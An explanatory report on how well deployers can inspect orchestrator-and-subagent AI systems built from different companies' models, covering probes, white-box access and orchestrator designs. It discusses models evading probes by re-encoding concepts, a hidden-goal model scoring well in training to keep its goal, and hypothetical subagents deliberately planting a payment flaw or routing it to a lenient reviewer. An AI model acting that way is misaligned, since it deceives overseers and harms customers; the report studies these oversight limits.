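# Interpretability gaps in orchestrator and subagent systems built from different models

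## Orchestrators, subagents and what white-box access means

In an orchestrator and subagent system, one AI model, the orchestrator, plans a job and hands parts of it to other models, the subagents. Some papers call the subagents "workers" or "experts". The orchestrator splits the task, chooses which models to call and, in some designs, reads and combines their answers. Nearly all of these models are large language models, which take in and produce text, and they usually communicate with one another in text too. A firm may want a cheap model for planning and the best available one for writing code, and these may well come from different companies.

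Interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal calculations produce its output, requires access to those calculations. In a system built from different models, the people in charge often have that access for some models and see only text for the others, which makes it hard to check what the system is doing.

Who has access depends on who runs the model. The deployer is the person or organisation that assembles and runs the system. A provider is a company that hosts a model and holds its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model turns input into output. The provider of a closed model keeps the weights private, so outsiders can use the model only through an interface. People can download the weights of an open-weight model, so whoever runs it can also inspect it.

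### Four models fix a bug

Suppose a software firm, the deployer, has a billing program that sometimes charges a customer twice when a payment times out. The firm gives the bug report to an open-weight orchestrator running on its own machines. The orchestrator writes an instruction for a coder, a closed model from company A, which returns a patch and a short explanation. The orchestrator forwards the patch to a reviewer, a closed model from company B, which returns comments. Then it passes the patch to an open-weight tester, also on the firm's machines, which writes and runs tests. If the tests pass, the orchestrator reports that the bug is gone.

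| Model | Who runs it | What the deployer can read |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator (open-weight) | The deployer | Text, weights, activations, gradients |
| Coder (closed) | Company A | The text that company A returns |
| Reviewer (closed) | Company B | The text that company B returns |
| Tester (open-weight) | The deployer | Text, weights, activations, gradients |

Now suppose the patch stops the double charge but also lets anyone cancel a payment, and the reviewer approves it. The firm would like to know whether the coder blundered or wrote the hole on purpose, and whether the reviewer missed it or let it through. The calculations that would settle this took place on the servers of companies A and B. The firm can study why its own orchestrator accepted the patch and why its own tester wrote tests that did not catch the hole. (It can do even that only because it runs those two models itself.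 Had it rented the same open-weight tester through a hosting company's ordinary text interface, it would see only text there too.)

### Weights, activations and gradients

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers, often several thousand of them. Each layer in a stack then combines the lists with the model's weights to make new lists. These intermediate numbers are called activations. After the last layer, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every possible next token. The program running the model picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The activations change with the text, but the weights stay the same across conversations unless someone trains the model further.

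Whoever runs the model can save the activations at any layer and change them while the model runs. *Out of Control* (2025), a paper that applies control theory to AI alignment, describes two standard interventions. Activation steering replaces an internal state s with s′ = s + δs, where δs is a small push in a chosen direction. Ablation sets the weights of one component to zero. Both interventions test cause and effect. If the firm's tester stops noticing payment errors after the firm ablates a component, that is better evidence of what the component does than observing its activations alone.

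Developers use gradients to work out which way to change a model's weights. If L is a measure of the model's error, the gradient ∇L lists, for each of the weights θ, how fast the error would rise if that weight increased slightly. Backpropagation computes the whole list in one backward pass through the model. Training by gradient descent then takes a small step in the opposite direction, θ → θ − η∇L, where η is the step size, and repeats the process many times.

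White-box access is the ability to read a model's weights and activations and to compute gradients through it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses the term for outside evaluators' full access to logits, activations, gradients and classifiers, together with the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further) toward their own objectives. The paper explains that companies hesitate to grant this access because someone with activations and gradients has a better chance of reconstructing parts of the model, perhaps even its weights. But a company can let evaluators work through an interface while the weights stay on its servers, or invite them on site. Whether a model is closed to a particular deployer therefore depends on the terms of access, which can vary.

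### Probes and AUROC

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input and scores them for some property, such as whether the model is being deceptive. The simplest kind is linear and computes σ(w · h + b), where h is the list of activations at some point in the text, w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant and σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. To build a probe, researchers label texts as deceptive or honest, run the model on them, save the activations and, without changing the model, fit w and b so that the scores separate the two groups.

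Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a blog essay for lay readers, uses the example of a probe for the concept "cat" to show how probes can fail. Researchers record the model's activations as it processes cats in various contexts, but they will not think of every context, so the probe will be biased toward the ones they tried. The model might also represent cats in biology, cats as pets and cats as metaphors in different directions, which is a bit far-fetched for cats but a more serious worry for a concept like ethical reasoning. If trainers penalize the model whenever the probe fires, the model may learn to represent the same concept in a rotated or spread-out form that the probe no longer detects.

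The numbers in w fit one model's activations. If the tester and the orchestrator are different models, they arrange their activations differently, so the firm cannot simply move a probe from one to the other.

Researchers usually measure a probe's performance by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. Suppose a probe on the tester scores three dishonest test reports at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three honest ones at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Of the nine possible pairs of one dishonest and one honest report, the dishonest report scores higher in eight (the exception is 0.4 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

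Most of a probe's alarms can be false even when its AUROC is high. Suppose the system does 10,000 jobs and misbehaves in ten. A probe that catches nine of those ten and wrongly flags 5% of the honest jobs could easily have an AUROC above 0.95, but it would raise about 509 alarms, 500 of them false. Whether the probe is useful depends on how much effort it takes to investigate each alarm.

### White-box access as a ground for optimism

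Some people who work on AI think that white-box access is a strong reason to expect that humans can keep AI under control. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (Belrose, 2023) makes this case by comparing artificial neural networks with human brains. A human brain has 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. Scanners pick up only coarse traces of their activity, and electrodes reach a tiny fraction of them. Parents and teachers therefore work from outside, with example, reward and punishment, and children often do the opposite of what they are told. But an artificial neural network is a computer program, and its developers have "full read-write access" to it, so they can compute how to change every weight to improve the behaviour they are measuring.

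Belrose went further and argued that gradient descent is almost impossible to trick, because the gradient depends on every part of the model's computation, including any secret murder plot. Gradient descent tends to favour the simplest solution that performs well, and a murder plot does not improve performance, so training should gradually remove it.

Later in 2023 Belrose and Quintin Pope expanded this into a longer essay, *AI is easy to control*, which puts the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. The essay adds that developers control everything a model receives as input, and that they can reset its memory and run the same experiment as often as they like, which no psychologist can do with a human subject. Byrnes (2023) quotes much of the essay in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*.

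Critics tended to take the argument as a claim about understanding. Soares (2023), in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, objected that there is a huge gap between having the weights and knowing what goes on in them, and that interpretability research is slow to close it. Pope replied in the same discussion that the point had almost nothing to do with interpretability. He argued that optimising a system from the inside works better than doing so from the outside, even if the people doing it have no idea how the system works.

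There are two arguments here, one about changing a model and one about reading it, and either can fail without the other. Byrnes, tired of the quarrel over "white box" and "black box", suggested dropping both terms and stating what everyone accepts. Anyone who trains a language model can view all its weights and activations and run gradient descent on it. But a satisfying explanation of why the model answered "apple" rather than "banana" might still take decades of work, whereas an aeroplane's designers could probably explain an odd tilt quite quickly. Some readers thought decades too pessimistic. Either way, access does not by itself provide an explanation, and sometimes people need one. *The Urgency of Interpretability* (Amodei, 2025) gives the example of mortgage assessments, where the law requires explainable decisions. Downloading every weight of an open model would not by itself give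 a lender the required explanation.

In *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”*, Mikhail Samin (2023) disputed Belrose's argument about changing a model, replying that a capable model with some unrelated goal would infer that it needs to score well in training, and would do so. Gradient descent would then improve its ability to score well without changing the goal. Belrose's reasoning has force only if a hidden goal lowers the model's training score, because otherwise gradient descent has no signal to change the goal.

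More recent optimists rely more on reading models' internals. Eric Ho of Goodfire argues in *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025) that biologists must make do with imperfect measurements, while AI researchers have "perfect access" and can run as many controlled interventions as their computers allow. Goodfire develops interpretability tools, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but Ho acknowledges that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour researchers will be able to explain. Goodfire's *Intentional design* combines the two arguments by proposing to use interpretability tools during training to shape what a model learns from each piece of data. In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, Garriga-Alonso (2025) cites work that trained a model against a lie-detecting probe as one reason to think that alignment is basically happening. But most of his case rests on models'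 behaviour and written reasoning, which an outsider can sometimes see without white-box access.

The "write" half of read-write access means being able to change any of a model's weights directly. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026), an AI agent builds neural networks by setting their weights in code, and is not allowed to train them. A fixed program scores each attempt, and the agent revises its code. Afterwards, a second model checks the saved networks for forbidden training and for edits that no one could interpret. The language tasks are narrow and have exact answers, so these networks are far less capable than a general coding model.

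### One model, one owner

These arguments are all about what "we" can do to an AI. The word is accurate enough inside the company that trains a model, because that company holds the weights, chooses the training data and can rerun any experiment. In the bug-fixing system, no single organisation has white-box access to every model. The firm has it for the orchestrator and the tester, company A for the coder, and company B for the reviewer.

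The quality of the finished patch depends on four sets of weights, and the firm can adjust only two of them. It could still use reinforcement learning, which needs only a score for the final result, to train its orchestrator to write clearer instructions or to stop calling a coder whose patches keep failing. But Belrose thinks training removes a secret plan because the plan is part of the calculation behind the gradient, and the firm cannot differentiate any calculation that includes a plan inside the coder. Company A could train that plan away if it knew to look for it, but it would be working toward its own objectives and could not see what the orchestrator or the reviewer computed.

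Belrose in effect limited the argument in a reply beneath Byrnes's post, writing that it holds in a wide range of cases so long as developers use white-box optimisation, as opposed to carrot-and-stick incentives or prompt engineering (careful wording of the input). Prompt engineering is most of what the firm has with a closed coder. Belrose added that even this would leave people better off than they are with other humans, because they can run many controlled experiments. That seems right, since the firm can send the coder one instruction a hundred times, change a sentence, send it a hundred times more and compare the patches, which no employer could do with a contractor. But these experiments only show how the coder behaves under the conditions the firm thought to try, and white-box access was supposed to improve on that kind of evidence.

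The argument about reading has the same problem. Goodfire's essay says that everything that happens in a model is in its computational graph, the full record of which numbers fed into which. For the bug fix, that record is split across three places that exchange only text, and no party holds all of it.

Samin noted in 2023 that future systems might combine many models that oversee and report on one another. He worried that if the whole system were one very expensive object, researchers could no longer run cheap, repeated experiments on it. The models he described could all be copies of one model held by a single company, in which case white-box access would still cover the whole system, but that access is divided when the models have different owners.

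The firm has one advantage over someone who can inspect none of the models, because its orchestrator's activations change in response to the coder's patch and the reviewer's comments. How much this helps depends first on how much of the reasoning the orchestrator does itself rather than passing along from the other models.

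## How much of the reasoning passes through the orchestrator

In the bug-fixing system, the orchestrator reads the coder's patch and the reviewer's comments before it reports that the bug is gone. Other orchestrators write a complete plan and stop before any subagent starts work, and some write nothing and only pick which model answers next. Even with full white-box access to the orchestrator, how much the firm learned about the fix would depend heavily on which design it used.

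Published systems fall into roughly three designs, though some have variants that cross the lines. The names below are informal labels.

| Design | What the orchestrator reads | What it writes | Who produces the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason, call, read | The task and each subagent's reply | Its reasoning and a request for each call | Usually the orchestrator |
| Plan, then hand over | The task | One plan, with an instruction for each subagent | The last subagent in the plan |
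| Choose only | The task and the conversation so far | Nothing | The subagent it selects |

### Reason, call, read

In *ToolOrchestra* (2025), Su, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA and the University of Hong Kong trained a small orchestrator to manage much stronger models. They started from Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion weights. Some of its tools are ordinary software, such as web search, a program that runs Python code and a function that looks up a flight's status. The rest are language models: the closed models GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, and several open-weight models for general questions, code or mathematics. The orchestrator calls a language model in the same way as it calls a search engine, by writing the tool's name and filling in its parameters. To compare the models it has short descriptions, which another language model wrote after reading each one's attempts at ten training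 tasks. (The description of Qwen3-32B rates it strong in biology but weak at exact chemical names.)

At each turn of a task, the orchestrator writes out its reasoning about where the task stands and what to do next, then writes a tool call. The surrounding program runs the tool and adds the output to the orchestrator's context, the text it processes at the next turn. The loop ends when the environment signals that the task is over, or after 50 turns at most. Every subagent's reply therefore passes through the orchestrator's layers, and the orchestrator produces the solution.

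Su and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which the model makes several attempts at each task and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The score of an attempt τ is

R(τ) = M · P if the attempt solves the task, and 0 otherwise.

M lists how often the attempt used each tool, whether it succeeded, what it cost and how long it took, with cost and time counting against it. Training rescales each entry to between 0 and 1 across a batch of attempts. P gives each entry a weight between 0 and 1 according to the user's preferences. For example, a user with confidential files could give a weight of 1 to local search and to open-weight models that run on the company's own server, and 0 to tools that send data elsewhere. When a task has a short answer, such as a name or a date, GPT-5 judges whether the orchestrator got it right.

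The reward counts the calls to each model but does not measure how carefully the orchestrator checks the replies. If two orchestrators make the same calls, one that copies GPT-5's correct answer gets at least as much reward as one that checks it line by line, and probably more if the user cares about time or money.

The trained orchestrator scored 37.1% on the text questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, compared with 35.1% for GPT-5 with search and code tools. The orchestrator also did slightly better on FRAMES, which asks factual questions that require several Wikipedia articles (76.3% against 74.0%), and on τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service conversations (80.2% against 77.7%). Averaged over the exam and FRAMES, the orchestrator cost 9.2 cents per question and GPT-5 cost 30.2 cents. Newer systems have overtaken these scores from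 November 2025. The *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (Sakana AI, June 2026) gives 50.0% on the full exam for a system that also combines several companies' models.

On τ²-Bench the orchestrator called GPT-5 in about 40% of its steps and used cheaper models or tools for the rest. Across all three benchmarks it made about eight calls per task. Roughly two in five of these went to closed models (1.6 to GPT-5 and 1.7 to GPT-5-mini), and the rest went to open-weight models (1.6) and to search and code tools (3.3).

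Counting calls is a crude way to measure how much reasoning each model did, since one call might fetch a date and another might solve the whole problem. Qwen3-8B's performance before this training is a better clue. With only search and code tools, it scored 4.7% on Humanity's Last Exam. When Su and colleagues let it call other language models as well, it scored 30.6%, and training then raised this to 37.1%. About four fifths of the total improvement came with access to the other models. The effects of access and training are not fully separate, because the untrained model called GPT-5 about six times per task and the trained one called it 1.6 times. Still, the orchestrator started as a model that could answer about one question in twenty without help from other models. Its activations may well show why it called GPT-5 and what it did with the reply, but not how GPT-5 produced that reply,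 because that computation ran on OpenAI's servers.

Other systems with the same loop differ in how much the subagents return to the orchestrator. In *AOrchestra* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the orchestrator can only delegate or finish. When it delegates, it specifies an instruction, some context, a set of tools and a model, and the subagent runs any commands and edits any files. The subagent typically returns a short summary, any relevant files or references, and error logs if something failed. The orchestrator writes the final answer from what the subagent returns. In the bug-fixing system, the summary might read "stopped the double charge, all tests pass" and leave out the lines of code that let anyone cancel a payment.

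The orchestrator may not write the final answer either. In *Small Model as Master Orchestrator*, Yuan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model that can make up to four calls at once in each of up to twelve rounds. It reads every result and a label showing whether the call worked, timed out or failed. When it decides to stop, a separate model that took no part in the training reads the whole record and writes the answer, though Yuan and colleagues note that the orchestrator could do this itself. All the subagents in their training pool were open-weight models, so a deployer with enough hardware could inspect every one of them, which isn't possible in a system that calls GPT-5.

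### Plan, then hand over

The Japanese company Sakana AI has developed an orchestrator that does all its work at the start. Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, trained a model with 7 billion weights, which they call the Conductor, to write a plan for other models to carry out. It reads the question and a list of available models. The list identifies the models only by number, so the Conductor has to discover through training which ones are good at what. It then writes some reasoning and three lists of equal length:

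- the number of the model that will do each step
- the subtask for each step, in ordinary language
- an access list, which determines whether the model at that step sees the earlier subtasks and replies

In one example, the Conductor is given a programming problem about counting certain stretches of an array. It assigns model 2 to develop an efficient algorithm and model 0 to implement it in Python, and gives model 0 access to model 2's work. A program extracts the lists, sends out the subtasks in order and returns the last worker's output to the user as the answer. A plan can have up to five steps. By changing the access lists, the Conductor can have each model build on the previous one's work, or have two models work independently and a third combine their answers.

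The basic Conductor never reads what the workers write. If the firm used it to fix the billing bug, it would produce instructions like "find the cause of the double charge", "write a patch", "review the patch" and "run tests and report". The firm could study every activation in the orchestrator and find nothing about the hole in the patch, because the orchestrator finished running before the patch was written.

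The plans in the paper also contain little of the solution. For a hard problem about spanning trees in a graph, the Conductor uses all five steps, instructing the workers to understand the problem, analyse the graph, develop a strategy, implement it and validate the code. It leaves the strategy to the workers. Even so, the plans help. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the Conductor scored 87.5%, against 84.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, its best worker on that test.

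The reward is simpler than ToolOrchestra's. A plan scores 0 if the program cannot extract the three lists, 0.5 if the workers' final answer is wrong and 1 if it is right. The Conductor gets no extra credit for doing more of the reasoning itself, and sometimes it delegates even the planning. Nielsen and colleagues call this "task abdication" and include it among the strategies they frequently observed, but they give no rate. In their example, the Conductor tells Gemini 2.5 Pro to analyse a programming problem and break it into subtasks. It tells the next worker to follow "the plan and assigned subtask provided by the first model", and the last worker fixes any errors and returns the code.

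Abdication makes it harder to monitor a system through its orchestrator. An inspector would look for an unwanted plan first in the planning stage, and here a closed model does the planning. The firm could still detect that its orchestrator had handed over the planning, since the instruction is in plain text. It could also read the plan that Gemini sent to the other workers, but not inspect the computation that produced it.

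Nielsen and colleagues also built a recursive version, in which the Conductor does read the last worker's answer, along with its own earlier output, after the first plan has run. It can then write a new plan, or return three empty lists to send the existing answer to the user. It learned to do this in a short extra round of training on 350 problems. On BigCodeBench, a programming test, the score rose from 37.8% to 40.0%, and the Conductor shifted work from GPT-5 to Claude and Gemini in its second plans, apparently because GPT-5 had done badly. The score rose by about one point on GPQA Diamond and did not rise on a mathematics competition.

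Even the recursive Conductor initially sees only the end of the chain, and the answer that reaches the user is still a worker's text. In one of the paper's examples it accepts the first answer as "correct and efficient". (The printed code seems to solve a different problem from the one in the question. This may just be a mix-up in the figure, but it makes the example poor evidence that the Conductor checks answers carefully.)

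### Choose only

Sakana AI released its commercial orchestrators, Fugu and Fugu-Ultra, in June 2026. Its launch statement, *Sakana Fugu*, presents them as a team of models that customers can use as if it were a single model. The two products work quite differently internally. The orchestrator in Fugu, the faster product, writes no text.

Alongside the usual scores for the next token, Sakana AI gave the orchestrator a second, much smaller output, called a selection head. The head takes the hidden state h, which is the list of activations from the final layer at one early position, and computes one score for each of the L workers in the pool. If f(h)ₐ is the score for worker a, the probability of choosing that worker is

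π(a) = exp(f(h)ₐ) / Σ exp(f(h)ⱼ),

where the sum runs over all the workers j. The chosen worker receives the query and writes the reply. Since the orchestrator does not have to generate any text, a request takes about as long as a direct call to the worker.

Training changes only the head and a small part of the underlying model. Any weight matrix W can be factored as UΣVᵀ, where U and V are rotations (or reflections) and Σ is a diagonal matrix that stretches or shrinks along each axis. Sakana AI kept U and V fixed in selected matrices and trained only the scales in Σ.

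In the first of two training stages, Sakana AI collected questions with known answers, ran every worker on each question several times and averaged each worker's results. If r̄ⱼ is worker j's average on a question, the target probability for worker j is proportional to exp(r̄ⱼ/τ), where the temperature τ controls how strongly the target favours the best worker. For example, if three workers average 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on a question and τ is 0.3, the targets are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Training adjusts the head until its probabilities are close to these targets, so the head learns how much better one worker is than another as well as which is best.

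The second stage uses whole jobs from coding assistants, with many turns, tool calls and error messages. Sakana AI switched to an evolutionary method for this stage, which makes many slightly altered copies of the trainable parameters, tries each copy on complete jobs, and averages the best copies to form the next starting point. The only training signal is whether the job succeeded. Belrose's argument that training removes secret plans relies on gradient descent, so it does not cover this stage, even for the orchestrator's own parameters.

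Fugu processes far more text than it produces. At each turn it processes the task and the transcript of earlier turns, tool calls and feedback, then chooses a worker again, so by the twelfth turn of a coding job, the workers' eleven earlier turns have all passed through the orchestrator's layers. Someone with white-box access could look for traces of the workers' mistakes in those layers, which would be pointless with the basic Conductor. However, that person would have to be at Sakana AI. *How Fugu Is Implemented*, a technical blog post, says that the public code repository is only an installer for the closed service. Customers also do not see which model handled their query, according to WaveSpeed's *What Is Fugu Ultra?*.

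Fugu-Ultra belongs with the Conductor, which Sakana AI based it on. Fugu-Ultra writes plans of up to five steps, with subtasks and access lists, and the last step's output is the answer. The workers can also use tools during a step, for example to run commands on the customer's machine.

It is less clear whether Fugu-Ultra reads the workers' results, but it probably does not within a single plan. Software around the models tracks which worker made each tool call and returns the result to that worker, so the plan can finish without further input from the orchestrator. Each worker sees its own actions and whatever the access list allows. Sakana AI separates the workers because they otherwise tended to follow the first one's approach.

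In later turns of a conversation, Fugu-Ultra probably reads some of the workers' earlier output. Sakana AI's developer documentation requires the customer's software to send the full conversation, including earlier final answers, with each request. The workers can also access tool calls from previous plans, but the technical report does not state whether the orchestrator can.

One of Sakana AI's examples doesn't establish whether the orchestrator reads its subagents' results. Claude Opus 4.8 traced a login error deep into a software library and reached a dead end. "At this point", according to the report, Fugu-Ultra called GPT-5.5 to look at the problem afresh, and GPT-5.5 found that the fault lay on the user's side of the connection. Fugu-Ultra may have reacted to the dead end, but a plan with the steps "investigate", "re-examine independently" and "fix" could have produced the same sequence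 without the orchestrator reading anything. Fugu-Ultra can also assign a step to a copy of itself, and that copy would read any earlier results on its access list.

### How much a choice can carry

Fugu affects the workers only by choosing among them, which puts a simple limit on how much its hidden calculations can contribute to a job. Sakana AI does not give this limit, and the calculation here is the report's own.

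Suppose there are L workers and the job takes T turns. Hold everything else fixed, including the task, the workers, the tools and any random numbers that they use. What happens then depends on the orchestrator only through its list of choices, a₁, a₂, …, a_T. There are L × L × … × L = Lᵀ possible lists, so the orchestrator can bring about at most Lᵀ different versions of the job. One bit is enough to distinguish two possibilities, and distinguishing Lᵀ of them takes

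log₂(Lᵀ) = T log₂ L bits.

With 3 workers and 20 turns, the limit is 20 × 1.585, or about 32 bits. That corresponds to about 3.5 billion possible lists of choices, and is the size of four characters of plain text. The limit assumes that the orchestrator cannot send signals in some other way, such as by delaying its choices. If it could also end the job early, the limit would rise only from 31.7 to 32.3 bits, because no further choices follow a stop.

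The real figure will usually be lower, because an orchestrator that favours one worker is more predictable. *sakana fugu*, an explanatory web page, gives shares of 60% for GPT-5.5, 29% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 11% for Gemini 3.1 Pro in coding jobs at a computer terminal. With those shares, each choice of worker carries at most 1.31 bits on average, or about 26 bits over 20 turns. Sakana AI's *Introducing Fugu Max and Fugu Ultra v2* (September 2026) announces a version with many more open-weight and specialised workers, but each doubling of the number of workers raises the limit by only one bit per turn.

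Such an orchestrator can still matter a great deal, because bits measure how many alternatives there are, not how much their consequences differ. Suppose the firm's coder has written a patch with a flaw in it, and one available reviewer would catch the flaw while another would approve it. The orchestrator's choice of reviewer is only one bit, but it determines whether the flaw reaches customers. An orchestrator that had learned to send risky patches to the lenient reviewer could do a lot of damage without writing any text.

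Sakana AI describes a case where switching workers seems to have decided the result. The job was to merge two versions of a program and work out a rule that turned given inputs into given outputs. GPT-5.5 set up the files and started the merge, which produced a conflict. Fugu then switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which rechecked the setup, resolved the conflict, found that neither version contained the right rule, and worked out the rule itself. Fugu's choice among three workers at that turn carried at most 1.6 bits of information.

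The orchestrator's choice of models can also lower performance. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, Fugu scored 59.0%, while Claude Opus 4.8 alone scored 69.2%. Claude's score comes from its provider, perhaps with a different setup, but if the two are comparable, Fugu would have scored about ten points higher by choosing Claude every time.

Thirty-two bits are too few to spell out a complicated plan. Suppose a system with a choose-only orchestrator produces an intricate security hole, hidden across several files of a payment program. The orchestrator may have picked the worker that wrote it, but the details must have come from somewhere else, such as the worker itself or the text of the task, so even a complete explanation of the orchestrator's choices would not tell the firm why the code contains them.

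This limit is much higher for an orchestrator that writes instructions. The Conductor's underlying model has a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, so each token it writes could carry up to 17 bits, and a 40-token subtask could carry nearly 700. Sensible English uses only a small fraction of that capacity, but even a short sentence can express things that no sequence of choices could, such as "do not test cancellations". The firm can at least read such a sentence. In the reason, call, read design, the limit is higher still because the orchestrator can write up to 50 requests, each after seeing the replies to the earlier ones.

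An experiment by Nielsen and colleagues helps show how much the written instructions add. They retrained the Conductor to choose only the workers and the access lists, and gave every worker the same instruction, "Solve the user question". With seven workers, at most five steps and a choice between full access and none, there are about 290,000 possible plans, so a plan carries at most about 18 bits. The table compares the results, in per cent, with those of the full Conductor and the best single worker under the same limits on reply length.

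| Test | Best single worker | Choices only | Choices and written subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 85.3 | 88.5 | 89.3 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 91.5 | 92.8 | 93.1 |
| RLPR (general reasoning) | 39.6 | 42.0 | 42.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 57.5 | 58.6 | 64.3 |

On the first three tests, 18 bits are enough to give the Conductor most of its advantage over its best worker, even without the written subtasks. On LiveCodeBench, most of the advantage disappears without the subtasks, although the standard errors there are about two points. Nielsen and colleagues attribute this to the many constraints and formatting rules in programming problems, which make precise instructions more valuable. Fixing a billing bug is more like those problems than like a short mathematics question, so an orchestrator for that job would probably have to put more into its instructions.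 White-box access to the orchestrator would then explain more.

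## What can be read inside an orchestrator

A deployer can learn which subagents an orchestrator prefers from the call log, without white-box access. White-box tools help explain why the orchestrator chose a subagent and help determine whether the system depends on the subagents it calls most.

### Favourite subagents

Before training their own orchestrator, Su and colleagues tried prompting existing models to orchestrate. They gave GPT-5 and Qwen3-8B 300 problems from Humanity's Last Exam and told them to get the best results at the lowest cost. Each could call GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and two open-weight Qwen models. Qwen3-8B delegated to GPT-5 in 73% of cases, while GPT-5 chose either itself or GPT-5-mini in 98%. Across the three main benchmarks, which offered more models, GPT-5 made an average of 5.6 calls per task to GPT-5-mini, 2.7 to GPT-5 and almost none to any other model. GPT-5's accuracy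 on Humanity's Last Exam fell from 35.1% with only search and code tools to 21.2% when it could also call other models.

Su and colleagues see two biases here, one toward a model's close relatives and one toward the strongest model regardless of price. The counts do not separate them very well. GPT-5 choosing itself fits both biases, because it was probably also the strongest model on the list. GPT-5-mini is a close relative, but it is also a reasonable choice for an orchestrator told to save money.

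*DecisionBench* (2026) measures how often orchestrators delegate to models from their own company, compared with random choice. In a pool of eleven models, GPT-5.5 did so 3.65 times as often as chance, though this comes from only 52 delegations. Gemini-3-Flash did so 1.48 times as often, over 594 delegations. But Anthropic's models showed no preference either way, and Gemini-3.1-Pro chose other Google models less often than chance (0.70 times).

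An orchestrator might favour a subagent from its own model family because that subagent is the better model. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) tests this by changing the labels that tell the orchestrator which family each subagent belongs to. In two mixed pools, subagents from the orchestrator's true family received shares 21.4 and 19.7 percentage points above an even split. Changing the displayed family shifted the preference, so at least some of it depends on the label.

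A model's popularity can also influence the orchestrator's choice. *Cost-Aware Model Orchestration for LLM-based Systems* (2025) describes an orchestrator that picked the same model for every question about an image, although that model's accuracy was only 0.414. The orchestrator tended to pick models with more "likes" on the model-hosting site Hugging Face. Without the popularity figures, it seemed to rely on prior associations with the models' names, and chose one object detector in 99.82% of cases.

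### INFORM

A call log cannot show whether the system would still work without the subagent it calls most. To investigate this, Ghosh, Nath and colleagues (2026) introduced a set of measurements called INFORM in *Disentangling Intrinsic Importance from Emergent Structure in Multi-Expert Orchestration*. They applied it to an orchestrator that is a small neural network rather than a language model. Each of ten subagents, or "experts", starts an answer, and BERT, an older and much smaller language model, converts the first 30 tokens of each answer into a list of numbers. The orchestrator uses these lists to choose which expert goes first and which follow. Each expert in the chain reads the previous responses and can correct or extend them.

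The main pool contains four copies of Llama 3.1, three of Qwen3 and three of DeepSeek-R1, each with about 8 billion weights. The copies differ in temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token. A second pool mixes models of different sizes, with Llama 3.2 at 1 billion weights, Qwen2.5 at 3 billion and Mistral at 7 billion. Ghosh and colleagues tested the system on GSM8K (school mathematics problems), HumanEval (short Python programs) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many subjects).

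The orchestrator computes a transition matrix C for each task. The entry Cᵢⱼ is the probability that expert j comes next after expert i, so each row adds up to 1. An expert's relational importance is the total routing it receives from the others:

uⱼ = Σ Cᵢⱼ, summed over all i ≠ j.

In a pool of ten, this could range from 0 to 9. Its intrinsic importance is

I(Eᵢ) = ‖∇ log P(Eᵢ | x)‖,

where P(Eᵢ | x) is the probability of selecting expert i for task x, and the gradient is taken with respect to hᵢ, the list of numbers that represents that expert's answer. The double bars denote the gradient's length. A large value means that a small change in hᵢ would noticeably change the expert's chance of selection. A small value means that the orchestrator would make much the same choice if the answer had been slightly different.

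Ghosh and colleagues tested which features of a task affect the orchestrator's choice of experts by deleting numbers from prompts, masking numbers, shuffling sentences and removing cues to reason step by step. On GSM8K, deleting or masking numbers shifted the choice most. On HumanEval and MMLU, shuffling sentences and removing reasoning cues had more effect. This suggests the orchestrator had learned to use relevant features of each kind of task, although it sometimes stayed confident after the changes had destroyed the question's meaning.

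The central finding is that how often an orchestrator selects an expert is a poor guide to whether that expert is needed. Ghosh and colleagues illustrate this with a programming task in which one expert writes a complete, correct function. Most of the logged calls then go to a second expert, which only adds comments and contributes nothing to the solution.

They also ranked the ten experts by each kind of importance after each of five rounds of training on each of three tests, which gave fifteen rank correlations. These ranged from 0.15 to 0.65, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Only one was statistically significant, but all were positive, and even a moderate relationship is hard to detect with ten experts. The results therefore don't establish that the two measures are unrelated.

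A more direct test is to remove an expert and see what changes. The table shows the effects of removing the expert with the highest intrinsic importance and, in the last column, the one that received the most routing. Each effect is a KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and equals 0 if they are identical.

| Test | Change in first choice | Change in routing | Accuracy lost (points) | Change in routing without the most-routed expert |
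|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.91 | 1.38 | 2.3 | 0.11 |
| MMLU | 0.43 | 2.37 | 5.8 | 1.40 |
| HumanEval | 0.85 | 0.30 | 3.4 | 0.81 |

On MMLU, removing the intrinsically important expert changed the routing 5.5 times as much as it changed the first choice (2.37 against 0.43). Ghosh and colleagues conclude that this expert matters mainly as a hub between other experts. But the ratio compares two effects of removing the same expert, so it doesn't show that gradients identify necessary experts better than call counts do.

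The last column is more relevant to that question, and the results are mixed. On GSM8K, removing the expert identified by gradients was clearly more disruptive than removing the most-routed expert. The same seems true on MMLU, but the effect of removing the most-routed expert varied so much between training rounds that the difference is not significant. On HumanEval, removing the most-routed expert was more disruptive. A firm fixing a billing bug might therefore learn more from its call log than from the gradients, if its orchestrator behaves like this one.

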